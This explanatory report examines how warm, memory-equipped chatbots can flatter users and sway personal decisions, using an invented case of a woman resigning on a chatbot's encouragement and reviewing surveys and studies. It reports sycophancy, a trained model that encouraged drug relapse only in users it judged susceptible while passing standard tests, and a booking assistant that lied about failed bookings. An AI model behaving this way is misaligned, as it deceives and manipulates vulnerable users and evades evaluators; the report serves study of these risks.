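# Psychological risks of emotionally adaptive AI that advises on money, lifestyle and identity

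## Chatbots as companions and advisers

Emotionally adaptive AI is software, usually a chatbot, that changes the tone or content of its replies according to the feelings a user shows or has shown before. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. People turn to them for company and comfort, and many ask the same chatbot for advice about a job, a partner, their savings or their sense of who they are. Much of the psychological risk comes from this combination, because the comfort may affect both what the chatbot advises and how readily a person accepts it.

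An invented conversation shows how a chatbot can mix companionship with advice. Ruth, who works in a hospital billing office, opens a chatbot at half past ten at night after her manager has criticised her in front of the whole office. She types that it was a horrible day and that she can't keep doing this. The chatbot, which has a stored note of her complaint about the same manager in March, replies that it sounds humiliating and that anyone would be worn out after months of it. She writes for another twenty minutes, feels better, and tells the chatbot that nobody else gets it. Then she asks whether she should just leave. It replies that she has put up with more than most people would and that her wellbeing has to come first. It adds that the £11,000 she once mentioned having saved would last nearly eight months at £1,400 a month, and offers to draft a resignation letter, which she sends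 before midnight.

The chatbot responds to a cue (Ruth's horrible day), and its reply slightly strengthens a bond that has been growing since the spring. It then gives advice, and Ruth makes a decision. The sum in the advice is correct, but the chatbot never asked whether she has a car loan or how long her last job search took. Each step could have gone differently, since a reply can console without agreeing and people often ignore advice. So evidence that chatbots flatter users, for example, doesn't by itself show that anyone resigns because of it.

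No single message in the exchange is outrageous either, which makes the problem hard to test for. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that most safety evaluations score one response at a time and can miss risks that build up over many responses that each look harmless.

*Personal guidance* is advice on what a particular person should do in their own life. Whether Ruth should resign is a matter of personal guidance, while how long hospital administrators usually take to find work is general information. *Personalisation* means fitting replies to a user's profile, history or preferences, as with the £11,000. It need not involve feelings, since a recipe that leaves out nuts for an allergic user is also personalised.

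*Warmth* is language that leads a user to infer friendliness and good intent. *Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with a user, or excessive praise, at the expense of accuracy or frankness. A chatbot that tells Ruth "that sounds humiliating" is being warm without taking a side, but if it tells her that she has put up with more than most people would, it is judging a dispute after hearing only one side. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses a practical test, quoted in Willison (2026), of whether the chatbot will push back, hold a position when challenged, keep praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly regardless of what the person wants to hear.

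A *vulnerable user* is someone who is more likely to follow bad advice, or would be harmed more by following it, because of age, illness, distress, isolation or lack of other help. Vulnerability can be temporary. Ruth is arguably vulnerable at half past ten on that Tuesday but might not be on a Saturday morning.

### Companion apps and general assistants

An *AI companion* is a chatbot designed or used mainly for an ongoing social relationship. Replika and Character.AI are designed as companion apps. Replika gives each user a single persistent companion, and Character.AI offers a large cast of characters, many made by other users. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general assistants, which their makers sell for writing, coding and looking things up. Nguyen and colleagues note, however, that some users deliberately steer general assistants into relationships.

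Most people who use chatbots for social or personal purposes mainly use general assistants. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who had used a language model for at least one such purpose in the previous six months. Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. The question covered every kind of use, so the results don't establish where the most intense relationships are, but they suggest that studying only companion apps will miss most of the people who confide in a chatbot.

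One system can now be both companion and adviser because a language model performs both roles in the same way, by continuing whatever text it receives. Older companion programs followed scripts, so they could produce a sympathetic phrase but could not work out how long a user's savings would last. Budgeting tools could do that sum but could not respond to a user who had been humiliated that day. A language model can move between consolation and arithmetic within a sentence. Memory and voice, which help an assistant with ordinary work, also make a companion seem the same from one conversation to the next.

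Users are unsure whether to call AI a friend. When Rainie and Husser offered three descriptions, 45% of respondents chose "just a tool", 38% chose mostly a tool with some friendly conversations, and 17% said the AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. But 31% of the same people said yes when asked simply whether they considered AI a friend. Any single figure for "AI friendship" deserves caution, because the answers differed this much between two wordings in one questionnaire.

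### Feelings, persona and memory

A text-based chatbot has only the words, their order and the punctuation to work from. Its model turns the whole conversation into numbers and computes which words are likely to come next. In the text it learned from, consolation often follows phrases like "I can't keep doing this", so a consoling reply becomes more likely. This doesn't require a separate program to detect that the user is sad, but some products add a classifier, a smaller program that labels messages as angry, distressed or at risk so that the system can change its reply or show a helpline number.

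Voice chatbots commonly use one of two designs. One converts speech to text first, which loses most of the tone. The other processes the sound directly, so pitch, pace and pauses can influence the reply. Both rely on outward signs, so someone who is joking, or who always speaks flatly, can mislead them. Text is still the main channel, with 67% of Rainie and Husser's respondents interacting mostly by text and 12% mostly by voice.

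The persona is the character a chatbot presents. Training gives the model a default manner, and the developer then adds written instructions before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. These may set a name, a tone and things to avoid. Users can add their own instructions. Among Rainie and Husser's respondents, 28% had told the chatbot how to treat them and 19% had named it, while 55% had customised nothing. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, likewise found that three-quarters of weekly users do not change the tone settings, so most people get the manner the developer chose.

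A name, a voice and emotional language make it easier to attribute a mind to a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the ELIZA effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, in which users credit a program with more understanding or empathy than its mechanism justifies. The paper adds that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent the effect.

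*Memory* is stored information about a user that a system draws on in later conversations. It usually consists of short notes ("works in hospital billing", "conflict with manager", "£11,000 saved"), a searchable archive of past chats, or both. Before the model answers, the system selects entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model itself doesn't change, and it has no information about Ruth beyond those entries. The entries can mislead by omission. If Ruth opens the app mainly on bad nights, they will mostly record bad nights, and a reply that draws on them will describe months of misery where a colleague might remember a bad March and a decent summer.

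### How many adults do this

Published figures range from 4% to 33%, mainly because researchers have asked different groups different questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) gives results from 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) summarizes Rainie and Husser's survey, which first screened about 4,000 internet users in May. For the UK, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a census-representative survey of 2,028 people, and Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025.

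| Survey | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Ever using chatbots "for emotional support or advice" | 10% of US adults; 20% of chatbot users |
| Pew Research Center | Ever using chatbots "for companionship" | 4% of US adults; 8% of chatbot users |
| Elon University | Any of seven uses in the past six months: entertainment, sharing experiences, personal advice, company when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplay, romantic chat | 27% of US adult internet users |
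| AISI | Use for emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% of UK participants; 8% weekly, 4% daily |
| Enock and Margetts | Use for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions | 31% of weekly users, at least occasionally |
| Enock and Margetts | Ever using an AI companion, with Replika and Character.AI as examples | 20% of UK respondents |

The results of the two American surveys are closer than they seem. Elon's 27% includes people who used chatbots only for entertainment, the most common of the seven uses. Of everyone in that 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 10% and 5% of adult internet users, close to what Pew found. Pew asked about "emotional support or advice" together, so its figure doesn't show how many people sought each. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under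 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share among the youngest adults is twice the overall figure.

Enock and Margetts's figures for Britain are probably too high. They recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and 93% of their respondents had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Nearly a third of the 20% they count as companion app users had used one only once or twice.

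Company records give much smaller percentages than surveys because they measure the share of conversations rather than the share of people. Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective, meaning emotional or personal in purpose, and under 0.5% as companionship or roleplay; a later analysis put requests for personal guidance at about 6%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. If someone asks for help with spreadsheets fifty times and with a divorce once, a survey would include them among people who seek personal advice, but only one of their 51 conversations would count as personal in company records.

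Elon University asked the companion users in its survey whether they had ever used AI to help them explore certain topics. The most common was health, fitness or lifestyle (67%), followed by major financial questions such as investments and big purchases (41%) and career or education (39%). About a fifth had explored identity and their sense of self-worth. The word "explore" is vague, and these figures don't measure how many people followed the chatbot's suggestions.

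### Why people value it

The most obvious reason people turn to chatbots is that they are always available. Ruth thinks her friends might be asleep at half past ten, but the chatbot answers in seconds. One of Elon's respondents, isolated by poor health, relies on AI for social needs, and another wrote that there is "always somebody there".

Respondents repeatedly mentioned freedom from judgement in their written answers, often together with privacy. In the same survey, 39% said they had told AI things they would not tell other people, and one respondent described talking to it about depression while putting on a smile for friends and family. Yet only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private. These findings are consistent if respondents mainly mean privacy from people who know them, rather than from the company that may hold the transcript.

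It is harder to show that low cost draws people to chatbots. A chatbot is free or cheaper than a therapist or financial adviser, so people with less money might be expected to rely on it more. Rainie and Husser's tables show this pattern for loneliness, with 24% of companion users with incomes under $50,000 having turned to AI when lonely, against 15% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. For personal advice the pattern reverses, with 33% in the lower group and 44% in the higher. Price may matter a great deal to some people without explaining who asks for advice.

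Elon University found that 77% of users often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, while 16% often or sometimes feel worse. Most (59%) would rather talk with friends and family, while 11% would rather talk with AI. The most common complaint is that the chatbot at times agrees too much (35%). The wider public is more doubtful. Yam (2026) reports in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support.

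### Three kinds of harm

Ruth's evening could go wrong in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

The relationship itself could harm Ruth, through distress or dependence, even if she never asked for advice. *Emotional reliance* means turning to an AI for comfort and for help in managing feelings, which Nguyen and colleagues don't consider a problem in itself. They call it *emotional overreliance* when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. Even then, they treat harm as a separate finding that depends on what happens to the person. If Ruth talks to the chatbot every night but sleeps well, sees her friends and copes at work, it's hard to say how the chatbot has harmed her.

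Ruth could make a bad decision. This does not require a bond with the chatbot, since a first-time user can lose money on its first answer. The outcome should be compared with what Ruth would otherwise have done, and a sympathetic friend might also have told her to quit. A bad result does not prove that the advice was bad, because sensible resignations sometimes lead to long unemployment. User satisfaction is also weak evidence of good advice. In Elon's survey, 59% of companion users called AI very or moderately helpful in making personal decisions, but Ruth would probably have said the same at midnight, before she knew the result.

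Ruth could also make a decision that is not really her own. Even if she finds a better job within a month, she may have resigned because a chatbot presented one evening's anger to her as a settled view of her life. Nguyen and colleagues count deferring important judgements to the system among the ways overreliance can appear. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes unreliable output as a malfunction and treats risks to human autonomy separately. This harm is the hardest of the three to measure, because it does not show up in a bank balance or symptom score. A researcher would have to find out whether Ruth, once calm, still holds the reasons she acted on, and whether she would ever have given those reasons without the chatbot.

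## How emotional cues, training and memory change the advice

A model, rather than anyone at the company behind Ruth's chatbot, wrote the sentence telling her that she had put up with more than most people would. Her evident misery, the model's training and the stored note about March may each have made that sentence more likely. Researchers can test each influence by changing it and keeping the rest of the conversation the same. All three can push a chatbot towards agreement, but the size of the effect varies widely between models.

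### Training on human preferences

After its first training, a language model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers usually fine-tune it next, which means training it further on examples of good replies. Then they have the model write two replies to the same message and ask a person to choose the better one. They collect many of these choices and train a second model to predict them by giving each reply a score. This second model is called a *preference model*, or often a reward model. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

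A short formula links the scores to the choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and for two replies A and B it amounts to:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB)

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A. The scores are rA and rB, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

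Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to Ruth's question about whether she should just leave. Reply A validates her, says her wellbeing has to come first and offers to draft the letter. Reply B says frankly that her day sounds rotten but that tonight is a bad time to decide. If 65 raters prefer A, a score gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, in A's favor reproduces their choices.

The last stage of training can turn this modest lean into a strong habit. If developers simply maximised the score, the chatbot would drift towards strange replies that the preference model happens to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as OpenAI did in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The chatbot is then adjusted to maximise its average score minus β times its distance from the starting model, where β sets the strength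 of the penalty. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.)

Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which each reply's starting probability grows or shrinks in proportion to exp(r/β). The odds of A against B therefore rise by a factor of exp(0.62/β), which is about 22 when β = 0.2. If the two replies started out equally likely, the odds are now about 22 to 1. The chatbot validates Ruth about 96 times in 100, although 35 of the 100 raters wanted it to be frank. With β = 1, it would have matched the raters' split.

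Real training is more complicated than this example. A chatbot can give many replies besides A and B, and one that is both kind and frank might score higher than either. The result also depends on the starting odds. A model that validated Ruth once in 1,000 tries before training would still do so only about 2% of the time after the same training. Raters may have preferred reply A for its length or its offer of help rather than its agreement. Developers also add scores for accuracy or safety, and may stop training well before the model reaches the solution in the formula.

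Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing replies are over-represented among those the preference model scores highly, with the highest scores counting most. Under light training, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies is enough to tell whether agreement will increase. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can outweigh a better average for the correcting ones. The score gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

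Real raters may not lean as far as 65 to 35. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines three large collections of human choices. In Anthropic's collection, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, 59% of choices favoured the more agreeable reply. The figure is also 59% for Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on replies, and 52% for Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. In the formula above, 59% would give odds of about 6 to 1, and 52% would give odds of less than 2 to 1.

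Much of this agreement was also justified because the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, when users made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a preference model trained on many cases of justified agreement may still learn to associate agreement in general with high scores.

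Developers now often replace human raters with an AI judge that follows a written rubric, which can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views. The team then trained a small model on each of 20 such rubrics and on its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with their opposites. The difference was small, and the team had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

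### Learning from users' ratings

Unlike paid raters, who judge strangers' conversations, users who click thumbs-up are judging replies about their own lives. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns directly from such clicks. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models.

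In one set-up, Williams and colleagues had simulated users tell a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and give a thumbs-up if the chatbot supported it. The model's behaviour was almost entirely safe at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the drug use. The researchers then made only 2% of the users behave this way, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged harm only in them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because nothing in the test questions suggested that a user was susceptible.

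Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. Scores on the standard tests improved, but the harmful behaviour remained. The researchers also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. This worked in some set-ups, but a booking assistant that had previously learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead.

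These results show that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products, because no real people took part and the researchers decided in advance what the susceptible users would reward. The experiment is still relevant to AI companions with memory, because a stored profile could supply the kind of cue that distinguished the susceptible 2% from everyone else.

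A milder version of the problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering people. Staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's written instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

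In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main training score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also wrote that memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

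OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. A trial that measures whether people like a chatbot's replies will tend to favour flattery.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and several newer ones, the same set of loaded messages with no information about the user, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The 2024 experiment and the withdrawn update are therefore poor guides to how any particular chatbot behaves now. Neither shows that learning from users is always harmful, since a thumbs-down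 often means that something went wrong.

### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether developers can avoid these problems by leaving users' approval out of training and changing only the chatbot's tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama) on the rewritten replies, without using raters or a preference model.

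The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after allowing for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points. This was substantial because the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

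Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence or two to the same questions. In some versions the user mentioned a feeling, and in others the user stated a wrong answer as a belief. In their example, a user says they feel down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model's reply corrects the mistake, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

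| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last figure comes from a separate calculation, in which the gap was 6.8 points for questions that expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. Sadness changed the gap significantly, but anger, happiness and expressions of closeness to the model did not.

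The article's summary gives a larger increase in errors, 10 to 30 points, but doesn't list the results behind that range. The overall average of 7.43 points falls below it, and the averages for sadness and false beliefs reach only its lower end. Some individual models had bigger gaps under particular conditions, so the range seems to describe the worse cases. The averages are a better measure of how much warmth typically increased errors in this experiment.

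Fine-tuning can itself damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style, direct and without emotion. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Damage from fine-tuning in general can't explain the result, though the styles may have differed in ways other than warmth.

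Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than retraining it. Accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in the larger Llama when users stated false beliefs. This matters for companion apps because a small company can give an existing model a loving persona with a page of instructions.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so warm language may tend to appear alongside evasion in the text that models learn from. Alternatively, earlier preference training may already have taught the models to prioritize harmony, in which case the warm examples only brought out an existing tendency.

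All four tasks had correct answers, unlike the question of whether Ruth should resign. The researchers report early evidence that, when giving personal advice, warm models also affirm users more in cases where they shouldn't, but the main results concern facts, so they apply most directly to factual claims within a personal question. If Ruth had written that she was miserable and thought people who resign can always claim unemployment benefit, a warm model might have been more likely to leave the mistake uncorrected. The experiment doesn't show how often real conversations combine sadness, a false belief and a question in this way, and the five models date from 2024.

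### Memory and user profiles

Training gives a model the same tendencies with everyone, whereas memory adds information about one person just before it replies. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, giving them either the profile, the full conversations or no context.

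The researchers adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each conflict ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and they counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user was at fault.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
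| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three models, a short profile raised sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. The rise didn't depend on how accurately a model had judged the student's personality. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, because unrelated conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

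The sample was a small group of students, and the researchers built the memory profiles themselves because companies don't reveal how theirs work. GPT 5.1 is an important exception because it didn't become more agreeable on this test when given a profile.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test, with 3,298 messages that invited agreement, each written for a particular invented user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another user's profile made little difference. The profile's content may have mattered more here than in the study with students' profiles because the researchers wrote each message to fit the person in the profile, while the students' profiles had little to do with the Reddit quarrels.

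They also varied how open the user sounded to disagreement. With no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the least open messages and 14.0% of the most open. Someone who writes that nobody else gets it, as Ruth did, may sound less open to disagreement even without asking for agreement.

How a system stores its memories also seems to matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that use memory systems with models that reread the earlier chats, in conversations where a user had expressed a misconception. The memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. This may be because a short note keeps what the user believed but loses the discussion that cast doubt on it.

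Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of a fixed user profile with those of memories retrieved for each question. Across 13 models, both made replies more sycophantic, but the profile had the larger effect. When the researchers reversed the preference recorded in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched sides to match.

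Wang and colleagues also studied the options a chatbot leaves out, which may matter more for life decisions than open flattery. They put 100 open-ended requests for advice to the models on behalf of 50 invented people and listed the suggestions that would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful suggestions when it had no profile of the person and 34.2% when it had one. The models' omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health. Users can't easily notice these omissions, because the suggestions they do see may all be sensible.

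The evidence is mixed. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) separates emotional validation from the tendency to accept a user's framing and goals. Personalised models gave more validation in every setting. They also yielded more easily in debates, while their independence in moral judgements didn't change. But when giving open-ended personal advice, they were more independent of the user's framing, perhaps because details about the person gave them grounds for a different view. Ruth's question is closer to open-ended advice than to a moral judgement such as "Was I wrong?", so memory, used well, might have made the reply both kinder and more challenging.

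### Useful personalisation and mirroring

Whether memory improves advice depends on how the chatbot uses it. Any competent adviser would want to know that Ruth has £11,000 saved, and a chatbot that uses this fact to work out how long she could manage is personalising its advice. The note about her conflict with the manager records her side of a dispute. If the chatbot treats that note as proof that the manager is a bully, it is mirroring her, which means repeating her own view to her as though it were independent support.

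*PersistBench* (2026) offers a formal definition for some cases. It uses questions whose answers should be neutral and factual, and counts a failure when a stored belief or personal attribute inappropriately pulls the answer towards the user's views. This works well for a question about interest rates but less well for Ruth, because good advice about her job should depend partly on what she values. If she cares more about time with her children than about promotion, a reply that ignored this would be worse.

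The scheme in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) is easier to apply to such decisions. It tests whether a system correctly ignores a memory, limits how far it applies, updates it or uses it. Ruth's chatbot should use the savings figure after checking that it is still current. It should not assume that her complaint from March describes her whole year. It should probably ignore any note that she once called herself a quitter.

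Another rough check is to ask what would change the reply. If Ruth's savings fell to £2,000, the advice should change. If only her mood improved, and her savings, contract and prospects stayed the same, the chatbot should adjust its tone but keep most of its practical advice. A chatbot that recommends resigning on a bad night and staying on a good one is basing its advice on her mood.

Users may not want strict limits. Wang and colleagues also had people rate how useful the replies were, and found that behaviour the researchers had classed as risky did not always make a reply less useful. Adapting to someone's mood might comfort a person who wants company, for instance, but be out of place in an answer about tax. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a preference model on users' judgements of how memory should shape a reply. That could stop a chatbot from bringing up irrelevant details,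 which people presumably dislike. But like ordinary preference training, it relies on what people choose, so if they enjoy having their views confirmed, the model may learn to use memory for that.

### Where agreement appears in real conversations

Most of these studies use invented messages or borrowed dilemmas, but Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a million real conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only one conversation per user left about 639,000, and an automatic classifier found 37,657 in which users sought personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, work and career 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The rest covered personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

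A second automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because spirituality came up much less often, relationships accounted for the most sycophantic conversations, roughly a third of the total. Typically, Claude agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user had asked it to.

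Users also pushed back against Claude more often when discussing relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral under pressure when it has only one side of the story, and the company used these patterns to retrain later models. The figures show only that pushback and sycophancy occur together. People may push back most on subjects where Claude is already most likely to give way, or they may supply more one-sided detail as they argue.

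The rates also depend on the grader, which was a Claude model. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, and the company acknowledges that the grader may have misclassified others. Conversations about spirituality are especially hard to grade because going along with someone's faith could be flattery or respect. In relationship conversations, the grader, like the chatbot, has only the user's account. It can detect that Claude sided with the user too quickly, but it can't determine whether the user was right.

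## How attachment to a chatbot becomes reliance on its judgement

Ruth's resignation depended partly on what the chatbot advised and partly on how much weight she gave its advice. She had been confiding in it since the spring, and by the time she asked whether to resign, she felt that nobody else understood her. Attachment like this often builds in stages. The chatbot responds to what someone says, the person discloses more, and they build up a shared history. The chatbot then starts to seem like a person, and the user gets used to coming back. The last stage, when fondness becomes trust in the chatbot's judgement, matters most for advice and has the weakest evidence. People can skip stages or stop partway, and many never become attached.

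### How the attachment forms

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, use three *affordances*, or possibilities for social interaction that a design offers its users, to explain why a relationship with a chatbot feels two-way. They studied Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers, but the affordances apply equally well to adults.

*Contingent communication* means that each reply depends on what the user has just said. A lonely viewer may feel close to a television presenter who can't answer them, but when Ruth describes being humiliated at work, her chatbot responds to what she said. People tend to disclose more when a conversation feels responsive and they don't expect to be judged, and their disclosures then give the chatbot more to respond to.

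*Relational continuity* is the user's sense of sharing a past with the chatbot. When the chatbot mentions a quarrel from March, the current conversation seems to continue an earlier one. If the chatbot then forgets a detail, the user may take it as a slight rather than a technical fault.

*Perceived subjectivity* is the impression that the chatbot is someone, with a character and perhaps feelings. Phrases like "I was worried about you" encourage this impression.

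Ruth doesn't have to believe that the chatbot is a person for any of this to happen. Coherent, emotional, responsive language normally comes from a person, so it gives an impression of a mind. Freire and colleagues call this effect *linguistic pareidolia* and compare it to seeing a face in a cloud. Namvarpour and colleagues found that users who knew their companion was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief.

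### Testing the steps over four weeks

The most detailed test of this process comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model.

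The researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour with a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the chatbot relationship-seeking, so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five versions of the chatbot, and assigned participants to them at random. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations.

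The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Step | What participants rated | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive reply | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Social partner | Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
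| Habitual return | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Habitual return | Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems with the AI, and using its information or advice | +2.7 |
| Usefulness | Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The chatbot's manner changed how people saw it much more than how much they relied on it. Topic mattered more for reliance, which was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed their emotional lives than among those who debated policy. Some of that gap may exist because policy debates produce little personal advice to act on.

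Participants could easily tell whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory had surprisingly few effects and moved their view of it only 3 points towards "friend". Relationship-seeking versions without memory still seemed more personalised than cold ones. Most of the effect in this trial came from a friendly manner, though four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter much.

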